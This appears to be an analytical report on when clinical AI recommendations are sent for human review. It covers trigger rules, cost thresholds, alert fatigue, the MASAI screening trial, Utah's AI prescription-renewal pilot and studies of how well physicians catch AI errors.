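The simplest rule escalates a recommendation to stricter review if it meets any one criterion, but this escalates more cases than people tend to expect. Suppose each of the five criteria flags 10% of recommendations, independently of the others. The chance that none flags a given recommendation is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the rule escalates 41% of all recommendations. If 60 in every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, then even if the rule catches all 60, only about 15% of the escalated recommendations are wrong. To escalate only 10% overall, a hospital would have to tighten each criterion until it flagged just 2.1% of recommendations.

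In practice the criteria overlap, since severe harms are often irreversible too. If each of the five criteria flags 10% of recommendations, the combined trigger rate could range from 10%, if they all flag the same ones, to 50%, if they never overlap. A hospital can measure its own rate by running the criteria on last month's recommendations without triggering any reviews.

The rule's main advantage is that nothing can cancel a trigger. Requiring two criteria instead of one would cut the rate from 41% to 8%, but a sharp disagreement between the AI and the physician would no longer trigger review by itself.

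A weighted score gives up that protection. In this example, each criterion gets 0 to 3 points and all have equal weight:

| Recommendation | Severity | Irreversibility | Uncertainty | Conflict | Equity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy dose, complete record, no disagreement | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Moisturiser for a patient with no earlier notes who needs an interpreter | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

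Adding points gives the moisturiser the second reviewer first. Different weights would correct the order of this pair, but in any sum, several minor reasons can still outweigh one grave reason. Adding points also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, whereas in Wu and colleagues' harm weights the last step is 16 times as large as the first.

A matrix prevents a low score on one criterion from cancelling a high score on another, because someone decides the response for each combination separately. But five criteria with four levels each make 1,024 combinations, too many for a committee to discuss, so people usually reduce the matrix to two axes, likelihood and severity.

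### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Tony Cox, a risk analyst, examined such two-axis tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He had four main complaints:

- Resolution is poor. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and it can give the same rating to risks of very different size.
- The matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst events are the rarest, it can do worse than chance.
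- Ratings are a bad guide to spending, because they don't show how much risk each measure would remove.
- Severity categories require subjective judgement when the consequences are uncertain, so two people can rate the same hazard differently.

A risk matrix can give a higher rating to a recommendation with lower expected harm. Suppose a hospital scores an error probability below 5% as low (1 point) and one from 5% to 20% as medium (2). On an arbitrary harm scale, it scores 10 to 50 as moderate (2) and anything above 50 as severe (3). The hospital multiplies the two scores to get a rating. A recommendation with a 4% chance of causing a harm of 100 has an expected harm of 4 and a rating of 3. Another with a 6% chance of causing a harm of 12 has a rating of 4, although its expected harm is 0.72, less than a fifth as large.

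Most of this carries over to AI recommendations. The negative correlation is plausible, since developers probably work harder to prevent fatal errors than trivial ones. Raters will also disagree, given how poorly Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed about harm.

Poor resolution matters less for a review trigger than for ranking risks, which was Cox's main concern. A trigger only has to sort recommendations into those that get a second review and those that don't, so poor resolution causes errors only near the boundary. Cox advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them, rather than rejecting them altogether. A hospital could follow that advice by roughly estimating the expected harm each cell implies, which requires a rule for trading probability against harm.

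### A simple cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *H* the harm if someone acts on it, *c* the chance that a review catches the error, and *R* the burden of the review, measured in the same units as *H*.

1. Without a review, the expected loss is *pH*.
2. With a review, the hospital pays *R*, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cause harm. The expected loss is *R* + *p*(1 − *c*)*H*.
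3. The review pays when the second loss is smaller than the first, which simplifies to *p* × *H* × *c* > *R*.
4. The threshold probability is therefore *R* ÷ (*c* × *H*).

With a review cost of 1 and a 60% chance of catching an error, the thresholds are:

| Harm if wrong | Escalate when the error probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 16.7% |
| 1 | never |

The criteria multiply rather than add, so a harmless recommendation, such as a moisturiser, does not trigger review however uncertain it is. A single confidence threshold for the whole hospital must therefore be wrong for some recommendations, since 95% confidence is enough for a harm score of 10 but far too low for a score of 100.

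The low threshold for grave harms is hard to use directly. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1.7%, a hospital would need about 180 consecutive recommendations of that type without an error. It will rarely have that evidence for uncommon, dangerous treatments. This is a good reason to handle these treatments by category, as oncology already does, and to use the calculation only for everything else.

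*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of why confidence isn't enough to decide which cases need review. It describes AI agents arranged in a clinical-style hierarchy, where a router assigns each case to a tier and agents can pass it to a higher one. When the agents requested human review, they often reported high confidence in their own assessment, and they made the request because they rated the risk as high. A trigger based only on low confidence would have missed those cases. The tests used benchmark cases, and the models rated both the confidence and the risk, so the finding describes how the system behaves but doesn't establish that it requested review for the right cases.

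### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that reviewers never reject a sound recommendation. If they reject 2% of sound ones, at a loss of 10 each time, the threshold for a harm of 100 rises from 1.7% to 2.0%.

Delay affects the thresholds more. If waiting harms the patient by 2 units, on top of the review's own burden of 1, both thresholds triple, to 5% and 50%. The harm from waiting differs from patient to patient, so a hospital can't include it in one fixed value of *R*.

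The rule also doesn't account for who bears the remaining errors. If the software underestimates *p* for one group, that group's members will tend to fall just below the threshold. Equity sensitivity therefore works better as a separate trigger than as another factor in the product.

Finally, the rule doesn't account for limits on reviewers' time. If the pharmacists can check only 50 drafts a day, the hospital should rank the drafts by *p* × *H* × *c* and review the top 50, because time spent on one case could have prevented harm in another. The number of reviews also affects their quality. If a tired reviewer catches 30% of errors instead of 60%, both thresholds double, so some of the extra cases no longer qualify for review.

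### Alert fatigue

Drug-safety alerts show what can happen when a hospital ignores this feedback. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, meaning that they dismissed the alert and went ahead with the order.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53%. The researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. This means that many alerts were useless, but clinicians also dismissed many that they should have heeded.

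The number of reminders seems to be part of the cause. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder in the same visit, a clinician became about 30% less likely to accept one. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may be harder to treat according to standard guidelines.

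Clinicians appear to comply with alerts more often when the alerts are sorted by severity. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that tiered its alerts with one that displayed them all alike. Clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the tiered site and 10% at the other. For the most severe interactions, compliance was 34% at the untiered site and 100% at the tiered site, because the tiered site blocked those orders outright.

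A verification trigger is harder to dismiss than a pop-up because someone has to sign. Fatigue would more likely lead people to sign without reading much, which override rates would not reveal. The alert studies suggest starting with few triggers, tracking each one's yield, and removing or tightening those whose yield stays low. A trigger with a 2% yield may still be justified if the errors it finds are lethal, though it should then look different from the others.

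### MASAI, a threshold tested in a randomised trial

The best evidence that a threshold can direct human attention safely comes from breast screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

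*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Readings fell by 44%, with no significant rise in false positives.

As in PRAIM, some of the extra cancers might never have caused trouble. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which women discover between one screening and the next and which screening may have missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in *The Lancet* in 2026:

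| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading therefore met the trial's test for being no worse than two readers, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but the result doesn't show that it reduced interval cancers.

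MASAI is stronger evidence than PRAIM because it assigned women to AI at random instead of letting the radiologist decide. Unlike most verification triggers, its score removed a second reader from a system in which everyone had two, so the trial tested whether a hospital can safely review less. It also differs in that the radiologists saw the AI's marks, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the threshold. The trial compared no other cut-offs, so a score of 10 worked but may not be the best threshold.

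### Prescription renewals in Utah

The company Doctronic is using escalation rules on real prescriptions in Utah. Its AI system handles requests for 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. State law would normally forbid this service, but a state office can waive rules for supervised experiments. The safety plan is Schedule B of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The service started in January 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

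The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, and then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the medicine is working. Under part 3B of Schedule B, a case goes to a physician in any of these situations:

- a pharmacist has a clinical concern about the renewal;
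- the patient asks for a human, which they can do at any point;
- the software finds that the case exceeds a preset level of complexity, that information conflicts, or that the patient may have a complication from the drug.

Another part of Schedule B adds a concrete trigger, a newer prescription in Surescripts with a different dose or schedule. Any one of these reasons is enough. They cover severity, uncertainty and conflict in some form, but none refers to equity. Schedule B calls the complexity thresholds "predetermined" but doesn't state them, so an outsider can't check whether the software applied them.

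The list of permitted drugs excludes many of the cases that a severity trigger would otherwise catch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) explains that the list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes metformin, although the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant for it, and originally included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

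#### The review phases

Press accounts of how physicians check the AI's decisions differ from the agreement, most clearly on the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample at that point, whereas part 3C of Schedule B requires a review of every decision:

| Phase | Schedule B, part 3C | Fierce Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
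| 1 | First 250 patients: physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Physicians review the AI's work |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients: physicians review every decision afterwards | The company samples 10% of cases |
| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Random sampling |

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes clinician review "soon after the prescription is issued" in phase two, which fits Schedule B. The office can amend the plan in writing, so a later change is possible, but the signed text is the safer guide. If 2% of decisions were wrong, a physician reviewing one decision for each of the 1,000 patients would see about 20 errors, and a physician reviewing a 10% sample of those decisions would see about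 two.

The move from phase one to phase two is the most important threshold in the pilot, because after it a physician can no longer stop a bad renewal before the pharmacy receives it. The state's letter requires Doctronic to demonstrate "consistent safety" first. Schedule B lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't specify the results required to pass. Data from 250 patients would also be weak evidence of safety. Even if no patient was seriously harmed, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, and with about 190 drugs on the list, many would have been tried in only one or two patients or in none.

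#### The first five months

The state published early results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because a patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

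The published figures are percentages without a case count. Applied to 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First reviewer agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First reviewer wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

If we treat every request for more information as a case the AI should have escalated, the rules caught 193 of 258 (75%). If we count only the 22 cases that neither physician approved, the rules caught 90%. Either figure would be respectable for an early system.

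The 97% figure should be treated with more caution than the 91%. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, not the other 655 renewals, so the second review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, who may share the company's view of what a normal renewal requires. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of plans for an independent review. The state has since started one, according to Fierce Healthcare.

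After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's analyses rated the AI's disagreements with physicians as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk. Physicians had to approve every renewal in that period, so the record is evidence about the AI and the physicians together.

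#### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that no refill is merely administrative, because each one is a chance to adjust doses and look for side effects and interactions. They warned that a patient who keeps renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

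The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was already reviewing every refill. That addresses the concern about phase one but not about the later phases, which are the purpose of the experiment. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

The May memorandum gives a better reply, which is that the comparison should be with ordinary practice, not an ideal consultation. Covering physicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease, and that a chat lacks the examination or personal acquaintance that other settings provide. The board's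 argument still holds, but only for drugs whose safety depends on how the patient has changed.

The memorandum responds by tightening the rules drug by drug:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel (which reduce clotting) | Ask about bleeding, neurological signs, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and escalate on any "yes"; a physician visit at about day 90 and current laboratory values on file |
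| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These are better triggers than "clinical complexity" because two people applying them would usually reach the same answer. The memorandum is more lenient about missing records. Doctronic would encourage patients to share their health record or accept a free video appointment, and would note the reason if they decline. A strict requirement could have excluded many of the people the service is meant for, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The drawback is that, for most drugs on the list, a missing record doesn't trigger a review.

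#### Status in late 2026

Physicians still had to approve every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The agreement's original 12-month term ended later that month, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme and dropped two drugs. It did not mention an extension. Slides that the State of Utah prepared for the board show only one drug removed.

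Utah extended this approach in October by announcing three more pilots, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One, from August AI, also renews prescriptions and screens patients for suicidality, among other things. Another, from Nolla Health, lets an AI system write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 Nolla patients and weekly for the next 400, then spot-check at least 10% each month. HealthDay adds that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee those reviews, which is an improvement on having only the company's own physicians check its work. The Nolla pilot also sets a weekly deadline for review, which Schedule B leaves open for Doctronic's second phase.

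### Recalibrating a threshold

Every quantity in the cost rule changes over time, so a threshold that was right when it was set can be wrong within months. A new model makes fewer or different errors, a new colleague reduces the burden of each review, and reviewers get better or more tired.

The evidence for changing the threshold is lopsided because unnecessary escalations are much easier to count than missed errors. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to overly cautious decisions. Removing the 87 unnecessary escalations per 1,000 requests would be reasonable if the software could recognise them, but a looser rule would probably also prevent some of the 193 that physicians considered appropriate. The state appears to see this danger. In its data sheet, it called overcaution "appropriate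 and welcome" in a new system and said the office was in no hurry to reduce it, TechTarget reports.

Phase one is the best time to tune the threshold, because physicians see every case and would notice new misses. Tuning is much harder later, when physicians recheck only a sample. If they recheck 75 renewals a month and the share of questionable ones doubles from 3% to 6%, they will see four or five instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be chance. A hospital should therefore try a looser threshold on past cases first, then recheck an enlarged sample of the cases that the new threshold no longer escalates. It can tighten a threshold immediately after a serious error, but should check afterwards that the additional reviews find anything.

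A model update calls for the same caution even if the threshold stays the same, because the old cut-off may let through different errors. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in *JAMA Health Forum* of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than the original received. One safeguard is to treat an update as a return to an earlier phase. In Utah, physicians would again approve renewals in advance for a set number of patients, including enough who take the blood thinners and steroids to show whether the stricter rules for those drugs still work.

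## Whether the review catches the error

Sending a recommendation to a physician protects the patient only if the physician notices what is wrong with it. In the cost rule, *c* is the chance that this happens. The rule's examples assumed 60%, but some measured rates are far lower.

### Four levels of review

The responses that Pan and colleagues describe amount to four levels. For the chemotherapy dose, they might look like this:

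| Level | What happens | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brief check | The oncologist reads the draft against the record | A plausible dose based on last week's creatinine |
| Independent reasoning with attestation | The oncologist works out a dose, compares it with the draft and signs a statement of reasons | A gap in the oncologist's own knowledge |
| Second clinician | A pharmacist or another oncologist assesses the dose | A mistake in the record that both of them use |
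| Team | Physician, pharmacist and nurse discuss the plan | A problem that each assumes another has checked |

Pan and colleagues want the team to judge whether the plan is safe and workable across professions, rather than repeat the same check three times. A nurse may know, for instance, that the patient has been vomiting since yesterday and is probably dehydrated. For attestations, they recommend free-text fields for specific details, because people can sign a stock phrase without thinking.

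The physician keeps the final decision even after a team review, and the patient decides when the choice depends on values. This rule settles a dispute between an oncologist and a pharmacist, but not one between two oncologists, so a hospital has to decide whether the second reviewer gives advice or holds a veto. ASCO's standards effectively allow a veto, since they let a hospital require a second practitioner to authorise an exception order. For a dose that can wait, a veto seems safer, with a third physician named in advance to break a deadlock. In an emergency, the responsible physician has to act and leave the review until later.

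### What happens when the advice is wrong

All four levels depend on the reviewer finding the mistake. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, that tested whether physicians catch errors in AI recommendations. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group got error-free recommendations, while the other got deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

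| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors had no effect on the three sound cases, the reasoning score on the flawed ones fell by about 28 points.

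Some of that drop may not be automation bias, although *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration document, uses the difference between the groups to measure it. The control group had correct advice on the same three cases, so a physician who rejected every planted error would still have had no help with those cases and would probably have scored below the control group. A third group working without AI would have separated the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

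A crossover trial of an AI system for lung pathology, which was not a language model, could make that separation because the pathologists also read the cases without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings with AI, including 120 in which the AI showed a wrong diagnosis. The pathologists still reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 (22%). In 93, they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI, but without AI they were also wrong in 81 of those and right in only 12.

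These pathologists caught about one in five of the AI's errors. They missed the rest mostly because the cases were hard, not because they deferred to the AI. Warning them about automation bias would do little for the 81. A specialist with different expertise or a further test might help more.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which deference was much stronger. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Senior reviewers are therefore a better safeguard than junior ones, but in this test they still missed more than half of the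 errors.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. Notes from consultations with and without the chatbot were almost indistinguishable, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. However, the physicians may have ignored the chatbot, and the researchers planted no errors for them to catch.

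### Judging first and prompts to reflect

One remedy is to have physicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the order with 70 US physicians and a customised GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 85%. Those who gave their own judgement first scored 75% before seeing the advice and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On final diagnoses and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

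The trial wasn't designed to test judging first as a safeguard, although its result appears to count against the practice. The AI scored 87% on its own, so following it usually helped. In the physician-first group, the AI received the physician's answers along with the case, so its opinion was not independent. Judging first should matter most when the AI is wrong, but the researchers had not selected such cases.

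*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on those cases. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could revise their own. The study had no randomised comparison group. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these, so recording a judgement first doesn't guarantee that a physician will stick to it.

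Physicians kept their own right answer much more often when they thought that none of the citations supported the AI's wrong answer (23 of 25 decisions) than when they thought that at least one did (8 of 23). The citations may not have caused all of this difference, since an error with a plausible source may also be harder to recognise. Still, a reviewer who checks only whether a source seems to support the answer could approve the most convincing mistakes.

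Prompts to think again have a mixed record too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 physicians trained in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, again with errors planted in three. Unlike in the Pakistani trial, both groups faced the errors, so the comparison is cleaner. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating supplied by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

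The traffic light showed physicians where to look, rather than only asking them to reflect. It might mislead them, though, by showing green if all three models shared the error. General advice to slow down has less support. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues titled *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. Cognitive forcing strategies are deliberate routines for questioning one's first impression. The trial predates this kind of AI advice, but a hospital shouldn't rely on a mandatory pause alone.

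### Blinded and unblinded second readers

A blinded second reader forms an opinion without knowing the first one, while an unblinded reader sees the first opinion and decides whether to agree. Either kind of review leaves two signatures in the record, but only the blinded reader has assessed the case independently.

Everett and colleagues' trial, in which the AI was the second reader, shows how much seeing the physician's diagnoses can change the AI's answer. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, and the sample is small, but the gap is hard to attribute to chance.

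Hospitals have long had the same problem with medication checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes independent verification from "primed" confirmation, for example when one nurse reads out a dose and the other agrees. It warns that a documented check may not be independent. Nurses skip or shorten checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms or the lack of a free second nurse, or because they think the risk is low.

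The evidence that double checks prevent errors is weak:

- *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues, which found that double-checking as nurses practise it does not effectively reduce administration errors. It suggests that unclear definitions and poor reporting of adherence may explain the result.
- An Australian hospital let a single nurse check drugs that had required two, including chemotherapy. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months a year earlier. The numbers are too small to show that one nurse is as safe as two, and they include only errors that staff reported.
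- *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates double-checking with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. But there were only 11 prescriptions with omissions among the 260 that staff had double-checked, and other differences in care could explain the association.

Simulation suggests that the results are disappointing partly because staff skip most of the double check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff prepared an opioid in a room with deliberate hazards. The median participant carried out one of the seven items in the double check. The most common item was checking the dose, which 48% of participants did.

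These studies mostly tested the double check as hospitals perform it, so they don't show that a truly independent check fails. They suggest that writing "independent" into a policy achieves little. For the chemotherapy dose, the software could hide the AI's figure and the oncologist's until the pharmacist has entered their own. The pharmacist and oncologist could then compare all three figures and discuss any difference, which they couldn't do if the figures stayed hidden. Blinding matters less for a patient's name or an expiry date, because there is nothing to calculate.

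### The objection that review shifts the blame

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the *BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) criticize this kind of safeguard more broadly, arguing that it shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

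If the endocrinologist accepts the AI's view, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the endocrinologist rejects it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI is right after that, the patient's cancer treatment starts late and the endocrinologist may be liable.

The FDA, the European Union and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this depends on clinicians reliably detecting errors in complex systems while also caring for patients. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they lack the power to prevent.

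The trials support the objection to treating clinicians as a failsafe, but they don't show that review is useless. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study kept their right answer in about two-thirds of the decisions where the AI was wrong. In the thyroid case, the paperwork also favors accepting the AI's recommendation, because rejecting it takes more work. A hospital could correct this by requiring a reason for either choice whenever a trigger fires.

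Pan and colleagues' framework partly answers the question of who is responsible, although they don't present it as a reply to the *BMJ* article. They would hold physicians accountable for judgement in the individual case, institutions for local validation and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and known limitations. This is fairer than holding whoever signs responsible for everything. But courts aren't bound by the framework, so the endocrinologist would still have reason to worry about a lawsuit.

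Others argue that human review can itself cause harm. Epocrates cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which collaboration between people and AI improved results when people outperformed the model and worsened them when the model was better. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, points to "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to reject algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Physicians in Wu and colleagues' trial often left out good advice from the AI, which fits this pattern.

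This is a serious argument against reviewing every recommendation, but a weaker one against reviewing only the cases that a trigger selects, because average accuracy across all cases can't show whether reviewers add value in those. A hospital still needs to count how often reviewers reject sound advice, or it will see only the benefits of its reviews.

### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, so the organisation must assign it to particular people and train them. Those people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the control to take it. They also need enough time and clear responsibilities.

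Time is the easiest of these to check. If an independent dose calculation takes ten minutes, 50 drafts take more than eight hours. If a hospital assigns all 50 to one pharmacist alongside other work, the pharmacist will sign them but probably won't recalculate every dose.

A competent reviewer is one who could do the task without the AI. A physician who has never dosed the drug can check that a draft is readable and matches the record, but can't judge whether the dose is right. For hard cases, the lung pathology results suggest choosing a reviewer who also knows more than the first reader.

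The reviewer also needs authority to stop the action. A pharmacist should be able to hold the infusion, not just leave a comment for the oncologist to read later. The nurse at the bedside needs the same authority, since the nurse may be the last person able to stop a wrong dose.

Finally, the reviewer must see the source data, or the outdated creatinine will go unnoticed again. The data must also be quick to reach. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, and adding explanations doesn't consistently help. Today's creatinine, with its date, should therefore appear beside the dose.

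### A rule for measurements that differ

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) proposes that sonographers reject an automated ultrasound measurement if it differs from their manual one by more than a locally set tolerance. The tolerance could be a percentage, or the usual variation between two people measuring the same thing.

Suppose the AI measures a thyroid nodule at 15 mm, the sonographer gets 12 mm, and the department allows a difference of 10%. For a discrepancy, Elnaeem's sequence is:

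1. Check the input, including the quality of the view, the labels and the position of the measuring points.
2. Repeat the image or measurement by hand.
3. If the disagreement remains, record the sonographer's finding as the main result and flag the AI's.
4. Escalate to the interpreting physician before anyone finalises the report.

The order is sensible because it starts with the explanation that is easiest to check, a badly placed marker, and brings in a second person only if the difference persists. It also prevents the AI's figure from being accepted by default. But the sonographer has usually seen that figure before measuring again, so the repeat isn't blinded. Hiding the figure during the second step would make the check stronger.

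Elnaeem adds a stricter rule for AI systems that classify lesions. If the AI rates a lesion as less concerning than the sonographer does, its output should never lower the recorded level of concern without a physician's review. The mammography experiment supports this rule, because readers more readily accepted wrong suggestions that made a lesion look benign.

The disagreement is reversed in the *BMJ* case, where the AI warned about a nodule that the clinician judged benign. Under the four steps, the endocrinologist would re-examine the nodule, record it as a benign cyst, flag the AI's warning and escalate the case. But the endocrinologist may already be the interpreting physician, so the clinic would need to name someone else in advance to receive escalated cases. Elnaeem wrote the rules alone and nobody has validated them, so a department should pilot them and set its tolerance from its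 own measurements.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

A hospital can estimate *c* as the trials did, by putting known errors into AI drafts and measuring the share that reviewers catch. If pharmacists catch 12 of 20, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. A small department may need to pool its results over a year.

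The share of all errors that the system stops is the trigger's capture rate multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, the system can't stop more than 60% of all errors, even with a perfect trigger.

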